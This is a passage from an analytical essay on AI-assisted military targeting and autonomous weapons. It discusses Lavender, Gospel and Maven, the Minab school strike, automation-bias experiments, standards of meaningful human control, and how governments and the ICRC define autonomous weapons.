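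Some weapons also make recommendations. Phalanx does so in manual mode, but it can only recommend firing its own gun at something its radar is tracking. Officers with a list of names could order a bombing, a raid or more surveillance, or wait a week. Nobody on the list is attacked unless someone acts, whereas a gun in automatic mode fires without further human action.

Errors in systems that only recommend targets may also be harder for an operator to catch. Phalanx classifies an object by its movement, which radar can measure, but no sensor can measure whether a man belongs to an armed group. The crew of the Vincennes could have read on a display that the airliner was climbing, while an officer looking at a wrongly listed name may see nothing that contradicts it.

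### What Israeli officers said about Lavender and Gospel

*‘Lavender’* (April 2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, reports the accounts of six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a program called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A second system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), reportedly identifies buildings and facilities. According to The Conversation, a third system called Where's Daddy? monitors people whom Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home.

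The officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war. They said the army gave them general approval to use the lists without checking why the software had marked someone or examining the underlying intelligence. They also said that the army usually bombed the men at home at night, with their families present, because they were easiest to find there.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it leaves open |
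|---|---|---|
| Up to 37,000 people marked | Anonymous officers | How many the army attacked |
| Errors in about 10% of cases | Anonymous officers | What counted as an error, and how many cases the unit checked |
| About 20 seconds to review each target | One anonymous officer | How long other officers took |
| 15,000 targets attacked by 10 November 2023 | The Israeli military | How many came from Lavender or Gospel |

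According to Ynet, the sources said that an army intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's results and judged 90% of them accurate, which led the military to approve wide use of the system. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. That figure is not a death toll, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and many of the dead were relatives or neighbours of the intended target.

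The officer used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was male. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* repeats another account from the Guardian, in which an officer claimed "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". These admissions come from people with first-hand experience, but they don't establish an average.

Many newspapers repeated the figures, but most of this coverage goes back to the same six officers, so the repetition can make the figures look better confirmed than they are. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 Magazine, which published the investigation with its sister site Local Call, had also shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian.

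Gospel's existence is less disputed, because the military itself promoted it. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. Israel had by then struck more than 22,000 targets. Critics said the system was unproven at best, and the military's claim is hard to test without knowing which strikes Gospel contributed to.

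### The military's reply and later evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that IDF rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In its published reply to the Guardian, the IDF added that it directed strikes only at military targets and operatives, and followed the rules on proportionality and precautions.

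The argument resumed in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary produced by the Guardian and named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) reports that the film draws on 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel and on earlier reporting. That is four times as many witnesses as in 2024, but the same journalist gathered much of the evidence, and the public still can't check the witnesses' identities.

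*Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military responded in detail on 1 October, stating that artificial intelligence "has never independently selected targets to strike". It said that authorised intelligence officers identify targets, other specialists plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. It described Lavender as a database that assists analysts, not a list of approved targets. Someone in the film claims that the military's directives automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. The military denied that its directives had ever done this.

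Several of these denials concern the rules, while the officers were mostly describing what people did under pressure, so both sides could be telling the truth. Whatever its official purpose, a database can also supply names that officers accept without much thought.

The two sides disagree more directly about what happened after an intelligence officer accepted a name. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the film's interviewees had served only in the first, with no access to the others. If later stages checked each person's identity again, a 20-second review at the start would matter much less. If they dealt only with the choice of bomb, the timing and the expected damage, a mistaken identification could have gone uncorrected. The military has not published figures on how many targets the later stages rejected, or why.

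Other researchers have supported some of the criticism but have not settled this point. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully verify the +972 claims without access to the systems.

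### Maven and the school in Minab

The American case involves the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders direct operations. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the war, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month.

A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because many teams worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets months before. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence, and warned that this would lead to mistakes.

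On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. In March, Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had put it at 175 or more, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's figure of 157. The mission also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

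The attack on the school and the large number of deaths are well established. There is also good evidence that the United States was responsible. Turse described a Pentagon report that an American missile had hit the school, and a "targeting error" that led to the strike. Several news organisations have since cited US officials who confirmed American involvement.

The reasons for the error are much less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. These explanations are compatible, but they imply different things about Maven. If an old record still listed the building as a military site, an analyst working with paper files could have made the same mistake. If someone warned that the record was wrong before the strike, people had a chance to prevent it. Reliance on AI would matter most if officers accepted a recommendation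 they would otherwise have checked, and no published finding shows whether they did.

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results of the investigation made public (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the attack. In 1988, it published a censored version of Fogarty's report on Flight 655 within seven weeks of the shootdown.

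Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, as The Next Web reported that month. Both companies have an interest in limiting their responsibility. Their statements are consistent with what is publicly known, but the evidence that could confirm or contradict them is in the unpublished inquiry.

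Commentators have often claimed more than this evidence supports. Within a month of the attack, Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the attack had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Petraeus is probably right, but he had no known part in the operation.

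### The argument from nominal approval

The most direct case for including these systems comes from Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972. Ben Daniel argues that when software generates thousands of targets and officers approve them in seconds, a human signature reveals very little about who is being killed or why. The argument can be set out in steps:

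1. A person controls an attack only if that person's judgement can change who is attacked.
2. To change a wrong recommendation, the person needs enough time and information to notice the error, and the freedom to reject it.
3. Officers who approve a name in seconds, without seeing the intelligence behind it, lack the time and information.
4. Their approval therefore rarely changes the result when the software is wrong.
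5. The operator of a weapon in automatic mode is in much the same position, with a power to stop the attack that is seldom usable.
6. The two human roles are therefore equally small, and anyone who worries about the automatic weapon should worry about the software too.

The first step of the argument is sound, though limited, and the earlier cases support it. In the Patriot shootdown of an American F/A-18 in 2003, a person may have approved the launch without exercising much judgement. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a 2019 study by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, which found that the operator accepted Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". In Hawley's account, by contrast, nobody at the command post intended a launch. But if Lewis is right, an operator was formally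 in the loop and added almost nothing to the decision.

Speed alone doesn't prove that approval is nominal, however, because an officer may need only a few seconds to approve a target that colleagues have studied for weeks. A low rejection rate doesn't prove it either, because a reviewer should accept most recommendations from a system that is usually right. A more useful measure is the share of the list's errors that reviewers remove.

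Suppose Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and an officer checked only that each person was male. If ten of those 100 were women, the officer would remove them, leaving 90 errors among 990 names, and the error rate would fall from 10% to 9.1%. The figure of ten is invented, but the example shows how weak the reported check was, since it could not detect a civilian man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

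The fourth step is therefore plausible for the officers who described this practice, and experiments on automation bias give some further reason to expect it. It remains unproved for the Israeli system as a whole, because nobody outside the military knows how many errors the later stages caught. Even less is known about Minab, because no public evidence shows how long anyone reviewed the target.

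### What a human decision adds

Officials usually reply that a person still decides. Those who would include these systems already accept this, but question whether the decision could have had a different outcome. A commander's signature is not enough to show that it could. Evidence that commanders often sent targets back, or that analysts had to record their reasons for accepting a name, would be a much better answer.

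The reply does identify a difference in responsibility. The crew of an automatic gun may have no time to stop a particular burst, but a commander who signs a list without reading it could have read it, or refused to sign until someone had. Calling the software an autonomous weapon could make that commander's choice look like a technical failure. Ben Daniel similarly worries that scores and procedures let officers see themselves as technicians and make mass bombing look like thousands of separate, lawful decisions.

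People also label the examples, set the threshold and decide which kinds of people the army may attack. One of the officers said that the number of people marked changed with the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. These decisions affected far more people than any single approval did, although the same is true of programmers' decisions about Patriot's classification criteria.

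### Whether speed is a choice

A ship's crew must act quickly when a missile is 14 seconds away, but an army that wants to kill a suspected fighter at home can usually wait. An alert from Where's Daddy? may add some urgency, since the man could leave again. Still, the difference supports the argument that the pace in Gaza was a policy, for which commanders and ministers are responsible, rather than a property of the software.

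The officers' accounts support it too. They told the Guardian that before the war, several people would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off. Fortune reported that the army had previously reserved such strikes on homes for senior operatives it had assessed thoroughly. After 7 October, officers came under constant pressure to supply more targets.

Better checks would have taken much more time, but not an impossible amount. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days for one officer. Spending an hour on each name would take 100 officers about 46 eight-hour days. The hour is only an illustration, and some cases might need longer. An army that considered such checks essential could have attacked fewer people or waited longer.

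Ben Daniel answers that the policy depended on the software. Two days into the war, according to an Israeli newspaper account he cites, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By day 35 it had attacked 15,000, more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014 and an average of about 430 a day. Ben Daniel concludes that AI made up the shortfall in targets.

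The software probably helped, since analysts could hardly have produced so many named targets as quickly by hand. But in the same account, Netanyahu says "I don't care about targets" and tells the army to bring down buildings. A government with that attitude might have bombed on a similar scale without a list. So the software's effect on the total number of deaths is uncertain, even if it strongly affected which homes the army attacked.

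Pointing to policy explains why the officers' role was small, but it doesn't show that the role was larger than critics allege. The US Army also chose, as a matter of policy, to run Patriot largely automatically in 2003, and this left crews with little influence over some launches.

### The cost of a wide category

The objection to a wide category is stronger. If recommending a target were enough to make software an autonomous weapon, the category would include the computer that ranks tracks for an Aegis crew, and perhaps also a spreadsheet of bridges sorted by military value and software that warns planners about a nearby school. A ban that covered all of these would be hard to enforce and could remove tools that protect civilians.

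Rules for weapons also address a different problem, which is how the machine itself behaves. Inspectors can test how a sentry gun responds to a person with raised arms, or require a switch that stops it. Lavender's recommendations could receive a careful investigation or a 20-second check, so testing the software alone would miss much of the danger. Rules about the review would be more useful. They could specify the evidence an analyst must see, require a record of each rejection, and make the army compare its expectations with what it hit.

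Lewis supports that last measure. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions and that AI can speed up such errors. He said the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations.

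Under a narrow definition, an army could avoid rules on autonomous weapons by keeping one person to approve everything. It is better to leave Lavender, Gospel and Maven out of the category but judge their human reviewers, like a Patriot crew, by whether they could realistically have noticed a mistake and prevented the attack. If an army connected the target list to a launcher, so that a score above the threshold released a missile unless someone objected, the software and launcher together would be an autonomous weapon.

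## Does a supervising human have real control?

Armed forces often defend automatic modes by pointing out that a person is watching and can stop the weapon. Whether this amounts to control depends on what that person knows, how much time they have and what they are free to do. An officer reviewing a list of recommended targets could spend another hour on it, but an operator supervising an air-defence system may have only seconds.

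### What an operator needs

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control over a particular attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets, including its known weaknesses. They must know enough about the situation, for example which friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby. They must also be able to question the system's choice of target, which takes time as well as skill. Bode and Watts add that operators should be able to abort the attack.

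If one condition is not met, the others may be of little use. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 could have held fire, but they had little information to help them judge whether the computer was right. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director could have kept the launchers on standby but did not realise what setting them to "ready" would do.

Operators also need the freedom to use their controls. They have less of it if they must ask headquarters first or expect punishment for letting a real missile through.

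### Three standards of control

Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It left the phrase undefined so that governments could negotiate its meaning. At a minimum, a person who presses a fire button because a computer recommends it, without understanding why, does not have meaningful control. Stricter versions require someone to deliberate about the target before every attack, which a Phalanx gun in automatic mode does not allow.

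Even campaigners for a treaty have sometimes read the phrase less strictly. According to Bode and Watts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to meet the standard, because they operate within tight limits, fire at munitions and let a person override them. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC again urged states to preserve meaningful human control.

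The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons. American officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that judgment does not require manual control. Designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise this judgment, which they may do when deciding where, when and why to use the weapon. A captain who expects a missile attack and switches Phalanx to automatic could meet the standard without anyone approving a shot. This flexibility makes sense because a ship's gun and a sentry gun need different rules, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a particular level of judgment was too low.

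The UN talks have combined the two ideas. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN experts' draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also describes how states should achieve this:

- They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission settings without a person's involvement.
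- They should make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- They should test the weapon realistically, train its operators and reduce automation bias.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each attack, or even to watch. A weapon beyond its operator's reach could satisfy the third measure by disabling itself after a set period, much as the Hague rules of 1907 required drifting mines to do. The measures are recommendations, and the experts have agreed on the wording only provisionally.

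### A catalogue of 28 air-defence systems

The case that supervision is often nominal rests largely on air defence, where automatic modes have the longest history. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems used by at least 60 states. Eleven are short-range weapons such as Phalanx, eleven cover a wider area, as Patriot does, and six are for stopping ballistic missiles. For each system, they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly the system can engage a target after detecting it in automatic mode, and how many targets it can handle at once. They then compared their findings with accidents such as the loss of Flight 655.

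Several short-range systems, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir, reportedly need only about six seconds from detection to engagement. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten, and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Designers of an Indian missile-defence system have described it as so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have gradually reduced the operator's control.

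They also argue that at such speeds, having to approve a launch differs little from being able to veto one. The operator can give the target about as much thought either way, but if the operator hesitates, a system that needs approval holds fire, while one that allows only a veto launches.

Legal requirements for a human decision can also have little effect. Bode and Watts cite a 1987 US law that allows missile defences to use lethal force only after an "affirmative human decision". The law does not define the phrase, and Hawley thinks that little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" is enough to comply in practice.

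The catalogue is weaker evidence than the accidents. It draws on manufacturers' advertising, official fact sheets and press reports, and Bode and Watts describe its entries as indicative rather than definite. They could not find out what rules crews follow, so some of these systems may rarely fire automatically.

The response times are also ambiguous, because they measure how soon a machine can fire, which may be earlier than it has to. If a crew in semi-automatic mode has 30 seconds to launch an interceptor, a computer that prepares the shot in 6 seconds instead of 16 gives them 10 more seconds to think. A faster computer leaves them less time only if the weapon fires as soon as it is ready. Some upgrades also give operators better information. The maker of Crotale, a French short-range missile system, says the system's infrared camera lets operators see whether an object is a dangerous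 aircraft or a toy drone.

The accidents show how supervision can fail, but not how often, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong.

### Watching for hours

Operators can lose track of the situation long before an alarm. Research on this began during the Second World War, when the RAF wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrols could keep watch effectively. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Later experiments found a similar decline in many other monitoring tasks.

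Bode and Watts, drawing on research by Hawley and his colleagues, describe two problems for operators: "underload", when they have so little to do that their attention drifts, and "overload", when they have more to do than they can manage. An air-defence crew can go from one to the other within seconds. In its own research, the US Army named poor vigilance as a key factor in the Patriot shootdowns.

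Mackworth's volunteers had to notice a faint signal, whereas Patriot's computer displays the threat and the operator has to notice when the computer is wrong. This can be harder when the computer is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found people made more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's software may therefore make its operator less likely to catch the remaining mistakes, even if the total number of mistakes falls. Shorter watches can limit the decline in attention, but they don't help an operator judge when to distrust the computer.

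### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice about a military target. The participants were about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Each participant looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to the participant's own country or an enemy.

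After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a supposed AI system or human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and randomized whether its advice was right. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

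Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on their background in AI, measured by knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants also relied more on advisers that had been extensively tested, and less on AI if they had done well in practice. Those with perfect practice scores changed their minds after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those with no correct answers.

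These results measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice. They also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's label first and may never form an independent opinion.

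Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to perform this task differently from the people who would do it in a real military situation. Their later work with Samotin casts doubt on that. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked for automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%.

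Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the rate in the matched public sample differed little between the two.

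The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as distrust of algorithms. That figure is questionable because the 516 trials they counted for cadets are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. The total therefore seems to include trials where a cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but it may not carry over to a trained crew on duty. The cadets were not tired or in danger, and no real aircraft depended on their answers. They also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The experiment tested whether people follow wrong advice, but not whether they fail to act when a system gives no warning.

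Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Training can also have the opposite effect, as it did when the army taught Patriot crews to trust the system.

### People misidentify targets too

Having a human decide does not guarantee a correct decision. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan occurred because troops mistook civilians for fighters and attacked them.

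In May 2011, soldiers in Kunar province saw people digging and moving rocks near a place from which the soldiers had been attacked before. One person seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The people were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers attacked them, killing one and wounding four.

More time does not always prevent such mistakes. In February 2010, a drone crew watched a group of vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours before helicopters attacked them, causing 23 civilian casualties. Analysts studying the video had told the drone crew that children were present. The troops on the ground who made the decision had the time and power to stop the attack, but they never learned about the children.

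The same problem affects soldiers' own side. According to CNA, friendly fire accounted for 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17%, in the major fighting in Iraq in 2003.

This evidence undermines the idea that having a person decide when to fire is enough to protect civilians. It does not show that a machine would do better, because CNA had no record of machines making the same decisions. A human check may still be useful, since someone who often misidentifies targets can catch some of a computer's errors if the two do not make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes are hard to avoid when the operator gets most of their information from the computer.

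In some attacks, people would die if a weapon waited for a human to decide. For this reason, Hawley would keep automatic mode for heavy ballistic-missile attacks, and others cite the attack on the USS Stark. These examples support automatic fire when missiles are likely and little else in the area resembles one, but they do little to justify leaving a weapon in automatic mode when an attack is unlikely and friendly aircraft are overhead.

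### Control before activation

CNA argues that people should make more of the important decisions before an attack begins. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did this by studying normal life in an area before an operation and placing snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for bombs and artillery. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. CNA attributes much of the improvement to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure.

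The organisation applies the same reasoning to the F/A-18 that Patriot shot down in 2003. An American E-3 radar aircraft had tracked the jet and labelled it friendly, but Patriot's operators had not matched that track to their own, which they could have done before the false alarm. Planners could also have set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and someone could have consulted a higher headquarters with a better view of the airspace.

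The main controls that commanders can set in advance on an automatic weapon are limits on area, time and target type. They can restrict the weapon to an area where they expect no civilian or friendly traffic, and keep it active only while an attack is likely. They can also have the target profile narrowed so that fewer objects match it. The RAF inquiry thought Patriot's profile should have been narrower.

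These limits reduce the number of possible mistakes but cannot correct one already happening. A friendly aircraft that enters the area at the wrong time and matches the profile has no further protection. Limits also protect civilians only if people choose them well, and the Russian forces who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia did not.

Bode and Watts disagree with CNA about which kind of control should matter most. They accept that design and limits on use contribute to control, but they think neither should outweigh the operator's part in a particular decision. CNA wants the UN talks to focus on preventing attacks on the wrong people, rather than on whether a person makes the final decision.

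CNA makes the better case about how to prevent most errors, since its examples show people failing even when they had full control of the trigger. But results alone are a poor test of a new weapon, because errors as rare as Patriot's in 2003 might not appear in testing. A capable operator is still useful for mistakes nobody predicted.

### Eight seconds to stop a launch

Suppose a land-based missile battery is in automatic mode. Its computer classifies a descending object as a missile aimed at the battery and will launch an interceptor in eight seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. The object is actually a friendly jet whose identification equipment has failed.

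The operator might need two seconds to notice the alarm and find the track, two more to read its speed, height and course, and another two to decide and press the button. That leaves two seconds for any further check, which is enough to glance at a second display but not to call headquarters and wait for an answer. These times are illustrative, and a stressed operator could easily take longer.

Two very different operators could be at the console. The first is five hours into a quiet watch, has no data link to other units, and learned in training to trust the computer. The second started work 20 minutes ago and has a display that combines information from other radars. They have practised with false missile alarms, have been following the jet on its way home, and may stop a launch without asking permission.

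| Condition | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the system | Not met: does not know that a descending jet can look like a missile | Met: has seen this error in practice |
| Awareness of the situation | Not met: has only the computer's label | Met: knew about the jet before the alarm |
| Time to question the label | Not met: would have to investigate from the beginning | Barely met: only has to compare the label with the known track |
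| Power to stop the launch | Met on paper: the button works, but there is no apparent reason to press it | Met: can press the button without asking |

The first operator has a veto but no real control, while the second has some control, though nearly everything that makes it possible happened before the alarm. Eight seconds would probably not be enough for either of them if six alarms appeared at once, or if the jet came from a direction the second operator had not been watching.

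When the operator can't tell whether an alarm is real, the result depends on what the weapon does if nobody acts. Suppose a real missile would kill 20 people at the battery, a mistaken launch would kill the jet's crew of two, and the interceptor always hits. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, holding fire leads to an average of 20*p* deaths and launching leads to 2(1 − *p*). Launching therefore leads to fewer deaths on average when *p* is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

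The probability could be far higher than that if the enemy often fires such missiles, or much lower if the enemy has hardly any and friendly jets pass every few minutes. In the second case, the battery should wait for approval. Commanders can estimate the probability before the watch begins and use it to choose the mode, but an operator can hardly work it out in eight seconds.

The three standards could lead to different judgements about the first operator. Bode and Watts would not call that operator's role meaningful human control. The American standard might be satisfied if a commander had good reasons for using automatic mode at that time and place. Under the UN experts' text, the battery could comply with the limits on targets, area and duration but not with the requirements on training and automation bias. The second operator could satisfy all three standards, unless meaningful human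 control means that someone must deliberate before every attack, which would rule out automatic mode for any operator.

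## How do governments and the Red Cross define an autonomous weapon?

Rules on human control apply only to the weapons that a definition covers, so governments have argued over the definition as much as over the rules. No definition is generally accepted. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a 179-page report by the UN Secretary-General, summarises the definitions, concerns and proposals that states submitted.

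The definitions serve different purposes. The Pentagon had to decide which projects its senior officials should review, while the Red Cross wanted to identify the machine functions that raise legal and ethical problems. Britain and China set conditions so strict that hardly any existing weapon could meet them.

### The American directive

In January 2023 the US Department of Defense revised Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after a person has activated it. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

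The 2012 version of the directive referred to a "human operator", and the 2023 revision dropped "human". Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the change did not open the role to software. Sari was still quoting the 2023 wording in August 2026.

The directive has a separate class for semi-autonomous weapons, which are "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon can still, on its own, find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when it fires and steer itself to impact. The class also includes missiles that lock on after launch, if the crew follows procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen targets when it switches on. A missile's class therefore depends partly on how the crew uses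 it. The same missile could be semi-autonomous when fired at a ship whose position the crew knows, but autonomous when fired into a busy strait in the hope that it will find one.

The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, weapons that an operator steers by laser or wire, and cyber tools. The exclusion of mines is the most debatable, because they arguably fit the definition. American diplomats have argued at the UN talks that a protocol to the CCW already regulates mines well enough.

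American policy normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. A weapon with a supervising operator is exempt from this review if it defends a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and does not target people. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still count as autonomous weapons under the policy and must meet its requirements for testing and human judgment.

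The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The directive is nevertheless often mistaken for a ban. The service describes these weapons slightly more narrowly than the Pentagon does, referring to an "onboard weapon system". That wording might exclude a system in which a radar on one lorry controls a launcher on another.

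### The Red Cross definition

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It arrived at this wording by asking which of a weapon's functions matter. Many weapons navigate and check themselves for faults automatically without causing concern. In 2014 the ICRC therefore proposed focusing on four "critical functions": acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. A year later it simplified the list by treating searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target as parts of selection.

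The definition covers any weapon that strikes whatever matches its target profile, whether or not the weapon can move and whether it is meant for attack or defence.

The ICRC does not want to ban every weapon that its wide definition covers. In a working paper for the experts' final session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It also wants to ban those whose effects users cannot predict, and would allow the rest to be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A government could accept the ICRC's definition and reject these rules, but many governments probably resist wide definitions because a weapon is easier to restrict later if a definition already covers it.

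### Britain's test of understanding

Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomy very differently in a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. An autonomous system had to be capable of "understanding higher level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action from several alternatives without depending on human oversight. A machine that followed rules, however complex, without a human level of understanding counted only as automated.

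No weapon could pass this test, so Britain could easily say that it had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. British diplomats applied similar reasoning to Phalanx in 2018. According to Sari, they argued that such a gun could detect a target within parameters its controller had set, but could not both detect and select one by its own reasoning. That same year, a House of Lords committee complained that the British definition differed from those of most other governments.

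The committee had a good case against the British test, which measured how intelligent a machine was. A machine that understands nothing can still attack the wrong person, and people may have no more chance to stop it than to stop an intelligent one.

Britain has since moved towards its allies' vocabulary. In 2022 it joined the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea in a paper on weapons that identify, select and engage targets. In its own policy that year, it opposed weapons that do this without "context-appropriate human involvement". In 2023 another Lords committee asked for an official definition, but the government declined to adopt one.

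### China's five characteristics

In a position paper for the UN talks in April 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
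- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five features in China's definition, almost none would qualify. The law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody could switch off. At the same meeting, China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Such a ban would have restricted China very little under its own definition.

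In 2022 China drew the distinction more openly, dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which the five characteristics described, and "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon could be highly autonomous as long as it remained under human control and people could suspend it at any time.

### Paragraph 25

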